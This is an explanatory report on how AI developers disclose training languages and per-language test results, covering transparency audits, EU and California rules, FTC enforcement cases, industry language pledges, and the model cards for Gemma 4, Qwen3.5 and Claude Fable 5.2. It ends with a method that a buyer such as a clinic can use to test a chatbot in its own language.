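The objections are much stronger against a broad label than against a narrow claim. A developer can fairly say that a chatbot "gives answers that local people also give to everyday questions about food, school and holidays in Egypt" if it has tested this with enough Egyptians from different regions and backgrounds. Adding more questions of the same kind would not justify saying that the chatbot "understands Egyptian culture". But if the chatbot fails on questions about breakfast and school holidays, the developer already has good reason to drop that broader claim.

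## What developers publish and what rules and pledges require

Outsiders can check a claim about languages only if the developer publishes evidence for it. Two audits from October 2026 found that few developers publish much, and no major law or pledge yet requires scores for each language.

### An audit of training-data disclosure

Stanford University researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. Disclosure improved in the 2024 edition and declined again in the 2025 edition. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies the 2025 index's 24 pretraining indicators to 41 entries from 17 families of models that anyone can download. An entry is one release, or several models that share documentation. For 14 entries, labeled open source in the paper, developers also released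 training code and either the training data or enough information to reconstruct it.

GPT-5.6 proposed a score for each indicator based on the official documentation, and both researchers then checked every score against the sources. The second researcher could see the first one's decisions, so the audit has no measure of how often two people scoring independently would agree. An entry scored 1 on an indicator if it met the whole requirement and 0 otherwise.

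| Requirement met | Downloadable only (27) | Open source (14) | All (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| Methods of processing the data | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Shares of each language | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shares of each domain, such as news or social media | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and every reported test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average total score was 8.9 out of 24. Developers usually disclose how much text they used but not which languages it was in. To meet the language criterion, they must list every language that makes up at least 1 percent of the data, give its share of the documents to two significant figures, and describe how they identified the languages.

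Only Llama 2 and the first group of Falcon models, from the United Arab Emirates, met this criterion. The next release from each family in the audit did not meet it, so no family's most recent entry does.

### How Llama lost its language figures

Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023) has a table of the languages in the model's training data, as identified by software. English made up 89.7 percent of the data, and 8.4 percent was "unknown", partly because that share included program code. German came next with 0.17 percent.

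For Llama 3.1 (2024), Meta described software that sorts text into 176 languages but did not publish each language's share. It gave only a broad mixture of 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the multilingual part was about 1.2 trillion. That is probably far more non-English text than Llama 2 had, but readers can't tell whether most of it was Spanish or how much was Hindi.

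Llama's total score still rose from 6 to 8 between the two releases because Meta disclosed more about its data processing and hardware, and this increase masked the loss of the language figures. Islam and Zaman point out that such a loss doesn't prove that a developer withdrew information or deliberately withheld it. They counted earlier documentation if the developer stated that it still applied, and they recommend that developers state with every release which earlier descriptions remain valid.

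### Why open data can fail the language criterion

None of the 14 open-source entries met the language criterion, even though outsiders can obtain or reconstruct their training data. The criterion covers only what the developer reports. To work out each language's share, an outsider would have to download a very large corpus, run a language identifier on it and determine how often the developer used each part in training. Two outsiders using different identifiers would also get different shares.

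A model can also score 0 on this criterion when its developer has published useful information. The 2022 report on BLOOM, a multilingual model from an international research project, lists the size of the training data in each of its 46 languages. BLOOM still scored 0, possibly because the report gives sizes in bytes and the criterion requires shares of documents, although the audit does not explain each score. BLOOM's zero is much less serious than Llama 3.1's, because readers of the BLOOM report can at least compare the amounts of Swahili and French in the training data.

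Meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee useful information either. With a cut-off of 1 percent, Meta could have met it for Llama 2 by listing only English and "unknown". Suppose the corpus for the Arabic chatbot from the earlier examples contains 10 trillion tokens. The 53 billion Arabic tokens counted earlier are about 0.5 percent of that, so if the share of documents is similar, the developer could meet the criterion without mentioning Arabic. For speakers of smaller languages, a list of languages with approximate amounts would be more useful than exact shares of the largest languages.

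### An audit of multilingual test reporting

The second audit covers test results as well as training data. In the paper that surveyed 51 benchmarks, Uppadhyay and colleagues also read the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Fifteen were downloadable and eight were closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer's service. Each release got one point for each of five things:

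- disclosing the languages in the training data;
- reporting at least one multilingual test;
- listing the languages tested;
- naming a method of detecting contamination;
- reporting what that method found.

The average score was 1.87 out of 5. Eight of the releases, or 35 percent, reported no multilingual test at all.

| | Downloadable (15) | Closed (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 2.47 | 0.75 |
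| Disclosed the languages in the training data | 60% | 0% |
| Listed the languages tested | 73% | 12% |
| Reported contamination results | 20% | 0% |

Nine of the 15 downloadable releases in the second audit got credit for disclosing their training languages, compared with 2 of 27 in the first. The audits used different samples and had different requirements. Unlike the first, the second has no rule about exact shares or labelling methods, so a developer could plausibly pass it with a description that would fail the first. Many developers of downloadable models give some information about languages, but almost none give figures that meet a strict standard.

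The second audit may even overstate how many releases were tested for contamination. It lists three, including a Gemma model counted for "quality reweighting", which favours better training text and would not show whether test questions had leaked into the data. Developers did not check any of the three releases for leaks of translated test questions.

Developers that do report tests rarely use the same ones. The three most common tests, INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, each appeared in only four of the 23 reports, so readers usually can't compare two models on the same test. Developers almost never used tests written in the languages concerned, such as the African collection AfroBench. The Indian company Sarvam trained a model on 22 Indian languages, but the evaluation it reported relies mainly on a new dataset graded by a language model.

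Uppadhyay and colleagues also checked safety, which was not one of the five items. Only four of the 23 releases reported safety tests in several languages: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Command A and Tiny Aya. The others tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests. The two Claude models are closed, so a developer can keep a model closed and still report safety by language.

Both audits measure only what developers publish. A developer may have tested a model in 50 languages and kept the results private. The audits also cover selected releases, so their percentages don't apply to all language models.

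### What the law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

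Annex XI requires the technical documentation to include the type and origin of the data, how the developer selected and cleaned it, the number of data points, and their "scope and main characteristics". Languages could count as a main characteristic, but the annex doesn't mention them. It also requires evaluation results, but doesn't require them to be separated by language. Annex XII lists what the developer has to give companies that build on the model. The list includes the type and origin of the data, but not its languages or any evaluation results.

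The European Commission's July 2025 template for the public summary is more specific. Developers must describe the linguistic characteristics of the training data as a whole, but they do not have to give each language's share, so a list of languages could be enough. They must also list the websites that supplied the most text, which gives readers some clues about language and genre. Websites in small languages are unlikely to be on that list.

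The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. It includes a form for technical documentation, which gives language, subject and geography as examples of characteristics a developer might describe. Developers give the completed form to regulators on request, and the code only encourages them to consider publishing parts of it. Meta declined to sign the code.

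California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. The summary includes who owns the data, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and when the developer collected it. Developers must also describe the types of data points, but the law doesn't mention languages.

| Rule | Who sees the information | Languages | Dialects and other varieties | Results for each language |
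|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Not named | Not named | Not required |
| AI Act, information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Not named | Not named | Not required |
| AI Act, public summary | Everyone | A general description | Not named | Not required |
| EU code of practice, documentation form | Regulators, on request | An example of what to describe | Not named | Not required |
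| California AB 2013 | Everyone | Not named | Not named | Not required |

A developer could therefore comply with all five and still not tell the clinic in Casablanca whether the model had seen any Moroccan Arabic. These rules have other purposes. The public summary, for example, is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, who care more about a text's source than its dialect.

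The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software for selecting job applicants, come closer to requiring disaggregated evaluation. The instructions for such a system must describe, where appropriate, how it performs for the particular groups of people it is meant for. Speakers of a language or dialect could be such a group, although the text doesn't mention them. The duty applies to the finished system, so it wouldn't cover a general claim that a language model is multilingual.

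### Challenges to unsupported claims

A false claim can be illegal even where no law requires a developer to disclose anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treats a factual claim about a product as deceptive if the company had no reasonable evidence for it. Two of its cases involved claims that closely resemble those about language coverage, although neither case involved languages.

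In December 2024, the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software. IntelliVision had advertised that its software had no gender or racial bias and was trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company lacked the evidence to claim equal performance, and its training images showed only about 100,000 different people, with variations of those images created by software. The settlement bars the company from misrepresenting how its software performs for different groups and requires it to support claims about accuracy with reliable testing.

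A developer makes the same two kinds of claim, one about performance and one about training data, when it says that a model "works equally well in 100 languages" and learned them from "billions of words". Counting machine translations of one English article as original text in 20 languages is like counting variations of one person's face as additional faces.

The other case, in April 2025, was about genre. Workado sold a tool for detecting text written by AI and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the company claimed to have developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model was suited only to academic writing. In independent testing, the tool was right 53 percent of the time on general text. A developer who tested Arabic only on news and then advertised support for Arabic chat would be taking a similar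 risk.

Both companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's evidence. The cases also show a weakness in relying on consumer protection law. The FTC acted against IntelliVision and Workado over specific statements that it could compare with the facts. A claim that a model is "multilingual" would be much harder to disprove, because the word has so many meanings. A developer worried about enforcement might therefore make vaguer claims instead of doing more tests. A duty to publish results would prevent developers from avoiding scrutiny this way.

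### The New Delhi commitments

Two voluntary pledges from 2026 deal directly with languages. Companies announced the first, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at an international AI summit in India on 19 February. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consulting firm The Asia Group, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, as well as the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

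In the first of the pledge's two parts, companies promise to publish anonymised data about how people use AI. In the second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", they promise to improve how they test AI systems in different languages, cultures and practical uses. According to an agency report in the Lokmat Times, the commitment preserves "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

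That flexibility is reasonable because no single test suits every language, but it means a company could meet the pledge by adding one translated test. According to The Asia Group, companies are to publish the usage data by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Its account includes no deadline for the language tests and no commitment to publish scores for each language.

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), who work for civil society organisations and universities, welcome the pledge as a "massive step forward" but warn that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and tell the communities that helped with the tests what has improved. They also note that a health test translated from English may include too few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India.

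The Asia Group expected companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, in which developers voluntarily answer a standard set of questions. At the summit, Anthropic announced a related project to develop locally relevant tests with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. But the pledge has not yet led to a common format for results. Eight months later, Uppadhyay and colleagues cited the pledge and still called for a standard "multilingual evaluation card" that would list the datasets used in each language and account for contamination.

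### The Gates Foundation's language commitment

On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation and 59 other signatories announced a broader goal. Within five years, they want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in current AI models to be able to use AI "in their own language and voice". The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and NVIDIA among the signatories. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also signed, but Meta and Cohere are not listed. Other signatories include government bodies from Britain and Senegal, the World Bank, and groups that collect data and build models locally, such as Masakhane in Africa and AI4Bharat in India.

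The signatories plan to work on openly licensed language data, tests that track progress, models and applications that any developer can use, and safe ways of reaching people. This goes further than the New Delhi pledge, because better tests alone do not give developers more text to train on. In the full statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the signatories also describe a need to "set benchmarks, and ensure model-makers use them", but they don't promise to make any developer use them. If developers used the benchmarks and each language had a separate score, outsiders could compare models even when the developers publish little themselves.

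So far, the goal is too vague to test, because the announcement doesn't list the languages or explain the estimate of 3.4 billion. Classes 0 to 3 of the resource scheme by Joshi and colleagues have the same total number of speakers. These classes include Indonesian and Hebrew as well as languages with almost no digital text. If the signatories used a similar definition, they could help hundreds of millions of people by improving support for a few widely spoken languages, without improving it for most of the 2,191 languages in class 0.

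The signatories also have not defined what it means to be able to use AI in a language. Their statement says that AI should work well enough for people "to accomplish what matters to them". That is a sensible standard, but it needs tasks and pass marks. The signatories promise to report progress as they reach milestones, and expect to work out the coalition's structure and governance over the following year. They have not promised to disclose the languages in their own training data or their scores in each language.

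### Reasons for withholding information

Developers keep some details private for understandable reasons, the most common being to protect trade secrets. Choosing how much code, mathematics and text in each language to include in the training data takes many expensive experiments, and a rival could copy the result for free if it were published. In December 2025, the AI company xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets.

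This is a better argument for withholding the exact mixture than for withholding all information about languages. A competitor would learn most from the proportions of the large components, such as English and code. Speakers of small languages mainly need to know whether a model was trained on almost no text in their language. A developer can show this by publishing ranges instead of exact amounts, as in this version of the invented Arabic figures.

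| Variety and script | Actual number of tokens | Published band |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic, Arabic letters | 50 billion | Over 10 billion |
| Egyptian, Arabic letters | 2 billion | 1 to 10 billion |
| Levantine, Arabic letters | 600 million | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Moroccan, Arabic letters | 200 million | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Egyptian, Latin letters | 30 million | Under 100 million |
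| Moroccan, Latin letters | 10 million | Under 100 million |
| Levantine, Latin letters | Not counted | Not counted |

A rival could not reconstruct the mixture from the last column, but the Casablanca clinic would learn that the model had seen very little Moroccan Arabic in Latin letters. Regulators already accept ranges for the total amount of data. AB 2013 allows general ranges, and the EU template has three bands for text. But the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which would be too wide to be useful for individual languages.

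Another reason not to list data sources is the risk of being sued. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and the share of each, including 4.5 percent from books. It also named Books3, a collection that contained pirated books, and authors who sued Meta in 2023 relied on that disclosure. The later Llama reports in the first audit don't include an equivalent list, although nobody outside Meta knows whether the lawsuit is the reason.

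Publishing each language's share of the data reveals much less about the use of copyrighted material than publishing a list of sources. For small languages, however, details about genre can identify a source. If a developer wrote that its Kiriol data consisted of one religious magazine, anyone could identify the publisher. Broad categories, such as "religion" or "news", reduce this risk. Under consumer protection law, accurately stating that a model performs poorly in Amharic is safer than claiming without support that it performs well in every language.

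Cost is a weak reason for withholding the amount of text in each language, because most developers already run a language identifier when they prepare their data. Meta must have had at least rough counts for Llama 3.1. Having speakers check those counts costs more, but not much. If a speaker needs half a minute per page, checking 300 pages in one language takes two and a half hours, and doing so for 50 languages takes 125 hours. Testing a model properly in 50 languages is far more expensive, especially if speakers have to write the questions and grade the answers. A small developer may be unable to afford that testing, but it can still publish "not tested".

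Developers could also argue that publishing safety results by language would show attackers which language to use. Secrecy gives limited protection, because attackers can find a weak language by trying several, but published results would save them time. A developer who finds a serious weakness could reasonably fix it before publishing the exact failure rate, as long as it warns companies that build on the model in the meantime.

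Keeping ordinary test scores secret is difficult to justify, because competitors can test a model themselves in any language once it is public. Withholding the scores mainly affects those who can't afford their own tests, such as a clinic choosing a chatbot.

### Access for auditors

When a developer can't publish exact figures, an auditor could check them in private by running a language identifier on a million random documents from the corpus. A language that makes up 0.01 percent of the documents would appear about 100 times, with a margin of error of about 20. At the false-label rate of 0.006 percent that GlotLID averaged across many languages, about 60 other documents would be wrongly labelled as that language, so people who speak it would have to check the labelled documents. The auditor could then confirm the range the developer published without revealing any document.

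Such access is rare. One of the 24 indicators in the first audit requires a developer to name at least one financially independent organisation with direct access to the training data, and none of the 41 entries met it. This matters less for the open-source entries, because outsiders can obtain or reconstruct the data without special permission. In Europe, regulators can request technical documentation and must keep trade secrets confidential, but they receive the developer's documents rather than the data itself.

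Bhatia and colleagues note that some companies choose which researchers get access, and such a company could avoid those most likely to find problems. They want independent evaluation by a wider range of organisations, and protection from legal threats for researchers who test models in good faith. For claims about languages, the auditors would also have to include speakers of the varieties concerned.

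## Judging a published claim

A buyer, regulator or journalist usually has to judge a claim about languages from the developer's own pages. Six questions are enough for most claims:

1. What exactly does the developer claim? "Trained on", "supports" and "performs well in" are different promises.
2. Which cells have training data, which have test scores, and which have neither? The total number of languages matters less than whether the reader's own language, variety, script and task are among them.
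3. Who wrote the tests, and who or what scored the answers?
4. What is the score in the weakest cell?
5. Did anyone check adequacy separately from fluency?
6. Which version of the model produced the results, and with what settings?

The first two questions take a few minutes to answer and are often enough to judge the claim. If a clinic needs Moroccan Arabic and the developer tested only Standard Arabic, the clinic will learn little from the other answers. If readers can't answer a question from the documents, they should treat the answer as unknown and accept only the part of the claim that the remaining answers support.

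A reader should be cautious if a model's documents give a language count without levels of support, an average over languages the developer chose, scores from translated tests alone, or results or wording carried over from an earlier version. All four occur in the documents for leading models of 2026.

### Gemma 4

Google DeepMind advertises "multilingual support in over 140 languages" for Gemma 4, but the evidence for that support covers far fewer. The 140 figure is the number of languages in the training data. Headlines repeated it, such as Geo News' *Google launches Gemma 4 open models with 140 languages, 400M downloads*.

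| Languages | What Google DeepMind publishes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Over 140 | A statement that the training data includes them | Whole family |
| Over 35 | A statement of support | Whole family |
| 14 | One average on MMMLU, a set of translated exam questions | All five sizes, from 67.4 percent (E2B) to 88.4 percent (31B) |
| Up to 12 | Error rates for transcribing speech, by language | E2B, E4B and 12B |
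| Up to 7 | Scores for translating speech into English, by language | E2B, E4B and 12B |

The model card gives the number of languages as 35 but doesn't name them, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) names none in its description of the training data. The weakest cell for text is therefore unknown. One of the 14 languages could score 50 percent, and the average would still be 88.4 if the other 13 averaged 91.4. The card also reports "major improvements" in every safety category without naming a language.

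The only results broken down by language are for speech. They come from the smaller models, because the 31B model doesn't accept audio. The scores below are in BLEU.

| Speech translated into English from | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| Spanish | 44.8 | 44.6 |
| Italian | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| German | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| French | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Japanese | 25.5 | 26.4 |
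| Chinese | 21.9 | Not reported |
| Average of the scores shown | 38.2 | 41.5 |

The 12B model appears to lead by 3.3 points, but its average leaves out Chinese, the hardest language for E4B. On the six languages the models share, E4B averages 41.0, and the lead shrinks to about half a point. The model card marks the 12B average with an asterisk and a note about Chinese, which a reader could easily miss. It also gives a lower average for E4B than the technical report does (35.5 instead of 38.2), so figures from the two documents aren't comparable.

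None of these tests measures how well Gemma 4 writes answers in a language other than English. A claim that matches the evidence would be: "Gemma 4's training data includes more than 140 languages. The 31B model averages 88.4 percent on translated exam questions in 14 languages, with no separate score for each language."

### Qwen3.5

The Chinese company Alibaba makes a larger claim for Qwen3.5, another family of downloadable models. It says that Qwen3.5 "supports 201 languages and dialects, up from 119", and gives Hawaiian and Fijian as examples of the additions. The model card from Alibaba's Qwen team gives the 397-billion-parameter version's results on eight multilingual tests.

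| Test | Subject | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Global PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 89.8 |
| MMMLU | Exam questions translated from English | 88.5 |
| MAXIFE | Following instructions | 88.2 |
| INCLUDE | Exam questions from many countries | 85.6 |
| MMLU-ProX | Harder exam questions translated from English | 84.7 |
| WMT24++ | Translation | 78.9 |
| PolyMATH | Mathematics | 73.3 |
| NOVA-63 | Questions from 63 academic disciplines | 59.1 |

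Qwen's card is better than Gemma's on who wrote the tests. INCLUDE uses local examinations, and speakers wrote the Global PIQA questions in more than 100 language varieties. The range of scores is also informative, although the tests differ in difficulty, because a buyer who saw only the 88.5 on MMMLU would not expect 59.1 on another multilingual test.

But the card gives only one average per test, so a Fijian speaker can't tell from it how well the model handles Fijian, or even whether anyone tested it in Fijian. The card also labels the 82 languages and dialects added since the previous version "supported", the same as the first 119, without showing whether the model performs as well in them.

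The developer also claims that the wider coverage allows deployment "with nuanced cultural and regional understanding", according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights*, which reproduces wording from the card. The INCLUDE score is some evidence that the model has regional knowledge, but little evidence that it can judge manners or adapt to a user.

The evidence supports a narrower statement: "Alibaba intends Qwen3.5 for 201 languages and dialects. Qwen3.5 397B averages 85.6 percent on exam questions in 44 languages, some of which require regional knowledge." That statement applies only to Qwen3.5 397B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba has since released a Qwen4 model meant to run on a customer's own computers. It has a new design and less than a tenth as many parameters, so a seller could not support claims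 about it with Qwen3.5's scores.

### Claude Fable 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed model. Anthropic states in its documentation, *Multilingual support*, that Claude works in "most world languages that use standard Unicode characters" (Unicode is the standard way of encoding text on computers). Unlike the other two developers, Anthropic publishes text results by language. These are Global MMLU results, each given as a percentage of the same model's score in English.

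| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 98.1 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| French | 97.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Italian | 97.7 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| German | 97.4 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Japanese | 97.4 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Indonesian | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
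| Korean | 97.0 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 96.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Arabic | 96.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Bengali | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 94.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 87.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

Fable 5.2 is nearly as accurate in all 14 languages as in English. Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the four models compared here, averages 96.3 percent of its English score but reaches only 87.0 percent in Yoruba. A company that reads about Fable 5.2 and then buys Haiku 5.5 would be relying on a different model's results.

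Reporting scores as percentages of the English score can also make a gap look smaller than it feels to users. The page doesn't include the English scores, but if Haiku 5.5 answered 90 percent of the English questions correctly, it would score 78.3 percent in Yoruba. It would then make almost 22 mistakes per hundred questions in Yoruba, compared with 10 in English.

Anthropic excluded up to 1.7 percent of the questions for each score because they went unanswered or its safety filters blocked them. This hardly affects the result for Haiku 5.5 in Yoruba. But the largest gap for Fable 5.2 is 1.5 percent, so the exclusions could be bigger than the gap. If more questions went unanswered in Yoruba than in English, Fable 5.2's true gap would be wider.

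The company ran every test at the highest effort setting, which lets the model reason longest before it answers. A customer who chooses a lower setting may get worse results. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 98.2 percent with reasoning and 55.6 percent without it on school mathematics in languages other than English.

Global MMLU covers 42 languages, but Anthropic reports scores for only 15, including English. Amharic, Hausa, Russian and Vietnamese are among the 27 left out. Because the questions are translated and multiple-choice, the scores are evidence that Claude understands written Yoruba, but not that it writes Yoruba well or knows how to register a business in Nigeria.

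The Arabic score of 99.6 is less reassuring for the clinic in Casablanca than it looks. The table doesn't specify which variety of Arabic was tested, and exam questions are normally in Standard Arabic. Anthropic also advises customers to submit text in its native script instead of a transliteration, which suggests that messages in Latin letters get poorer results, though the page has no figures for them. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists ten menu languages, which don't include Arabic, and invites users to chat "in any language".

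A claim of the right strength would be: "At its highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 answers translated multiple-choice questions in 14 languages almost as accurately as in English. Its lowest score, in Yoruba, is 98.5 percent of its English score."

None of the scores for Gemma, Qwen or Claude measures adequacy separately from fluency in open-ended answers. A reader who wants that measurement has to find an outside study or ask speakers of the language.

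### Results and wording that outlast a model

Developers revise models faster than they revise the pages that describe them. In October 2025, Anthropic told customers that Claude had "consistent relative performance across both widely-spoken and lower-resource languages", on a page covering the Claude 4 models and older ones. The sentence was still on Anthropic's page in June 2026. It has since been removed, and according to the current table it would not hold for Haiku 5.5. Anyone who copied it into a product description should remove it.

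Published scores can also come from an earlier model than the one a buyer is considering. According to a commenter's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Mythos 5 averaged 93.2 percent on Global MMLU, 92.9 on MILU and 90.5 on INCLUDE. INCLUDE uses local questions, so one objection to the table above doesn't apply to its result. But all three figures are averages, and they are for an earlier model. A buyer of Fable 5.2 could ask Anthropic for the new model's INCLUDE scores by language.

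OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publication because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. A reader who quotes a score should note the document's date as well as the model's name.

Some mistakes can be found only by comparing two pages. Google's product page for Gemma 4 lists a score of 85.2 percent for the 31B model in a row labelled MMMLU, a multilingual test. The model card and the technical report give 88.4 for MMMLU and 85.2 for MMLU Pro, a different test in English. All five numbers in the row match MMLU Pro. This is probably a labelling error, and it makes the models look worse, but a journalist who quoted the row would present English results as multilingual ones.

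### How far the gap to English has narrowed

The gap has become small for the strongest models on the tests that developers usually report. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* compared successive models on MGSMv2, a version of the mathematics test MGSM.

| Model | Average in other languages | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.3% | 4.1 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.3% | 1.4 points |
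| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.2% | 1.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.3% | 0.4 points |

The gap shrank from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 by more than chance would explain, since the 95 percent intervals don't overlap. Smaller models have larger gaps. Gemma 3's was 7.9 points at 12 billion parameters and 13.4 points at 4 billion.

The change since 2024 is even larger. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 percent on a school science test in English, 27.3 percent in Yoruba and 6.1 percent in Amharic. Its Yoruba score was about a third of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is 98.5 percent of its English score, but on a different test, so the comparison shows only roughly how much has changed.

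The gap between English and other languages has narrowed partly because the tests have become too easy, and it still appears on harder tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The Chinese model Kimi 2.6 scored 51.7 percent in English but only 36.9 in Spanish and French and 37.1 in German, even though all three languages have a great deal of training text.

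Small weaknesses can add up over many steps. Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 93.6 percent of the time in English and 90.5 percent of the time in Spanish, it will finish about 52 percent of the English tasks and 37 percent of the Spanish ones. A 3-point difference per step, which might look minor in an exam score, becomes a 15-point difference per task. A company that wants an agent to book appointments in Spanish should therefore look for results on agent tasks, whatever the exam scores are.

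The narrowing is also best documented for a small set of languages. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, a report on OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, gives the number of languages as 13 but lists 14, the same 14 that Anthropic uses. Two of them, Swahili and Yoruba, are African. A year earlier, OpenAI had also tested GPT-4o in Amharic, Hausa and Northern Sotho, none of which is on Slator's list.

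All 14 languages belong to the four better-resourced classes in the scheme by Joshi and colleagues. Most languages belong to the two lowest classes. The lists have no separate entries for spoken Arabic dialects or Hindi in Latin letters. The current results therefore support the claim that the best models have nearly closed the gap on translated exams in these 14 languages. For most other languages, developers have published too little to show whether the gap is closing at the same rate.

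### A check that a buyer can afford

A buyer whose cell is missing from the documents can first ask the developer for its score, which costs nothing. If there is no score, the buyer can run a small test of its own. The clinic in Casablanca could do it in five steps:

1. Choose one cell, such as patients' questions about appointments and medicines in Moroccan Arabic, in Latin letters.
2. Collect 60 questions on different matters from people who normally write this way, with names and other personal details removed.
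3. Define a serious error before seeing any answers. For the clinic, this could be a wrong dose, a wrong date or advice that might delay urgent care.
4. Put the questions to the exact product, version and settings that it plans to use.
5. Have a Moroccan speaker with medical training judge whether each answer is right, and another speaker judge whether it reads naturally.

Each rater needs three hours to judge 60 answers at three minutes each. The number of serious errors they find then gives an upper limit on how common such errors are likely to be.

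| Serious errors in 60 answers | Rate in the sample | True rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 8% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% |

The first row follows from this calculation. If the true rate of serious errors were 5 percent, each answer would have a 95 percent chance of having none, and all 60 would have none only 4.6 percent of the time (0.95^60). A sample with no serious errors is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 5 percent.

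The limit applies to one cell. If the clinic split the 60 questions equally between Arabic and Latin letters and found no errors, it could say only that the error rate in each script is probably below 10 percent. Asking the same 60 questions several times would not lower the limit much. Raters can also miss errors, and if they catch only four out of five, the limit for a sample in which they find none rises from 5 to about 6 percent.

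Sixty answers can be enough to reject a bad product, but they are often too few to approve one whose errors could cause harm. Even if none of the sixty contains a serious error, the true rate could still be just under 5 percent, or almost 50 serious errors a month for a clinic chatbot that answers 1,000 questions. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 answers without a serious error. Until then, the clinic could let the chatbot handle opening hours and appointments and have a nurse check anything about medicines.

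A sample of this size is also too small to show which of two similar products is better. If one makes 3 serious errors in 60 answers and the other makes 8, the difference could be due to chance. The clinic should keep its questions private and retest the product with them whenever the supplier changes the model.
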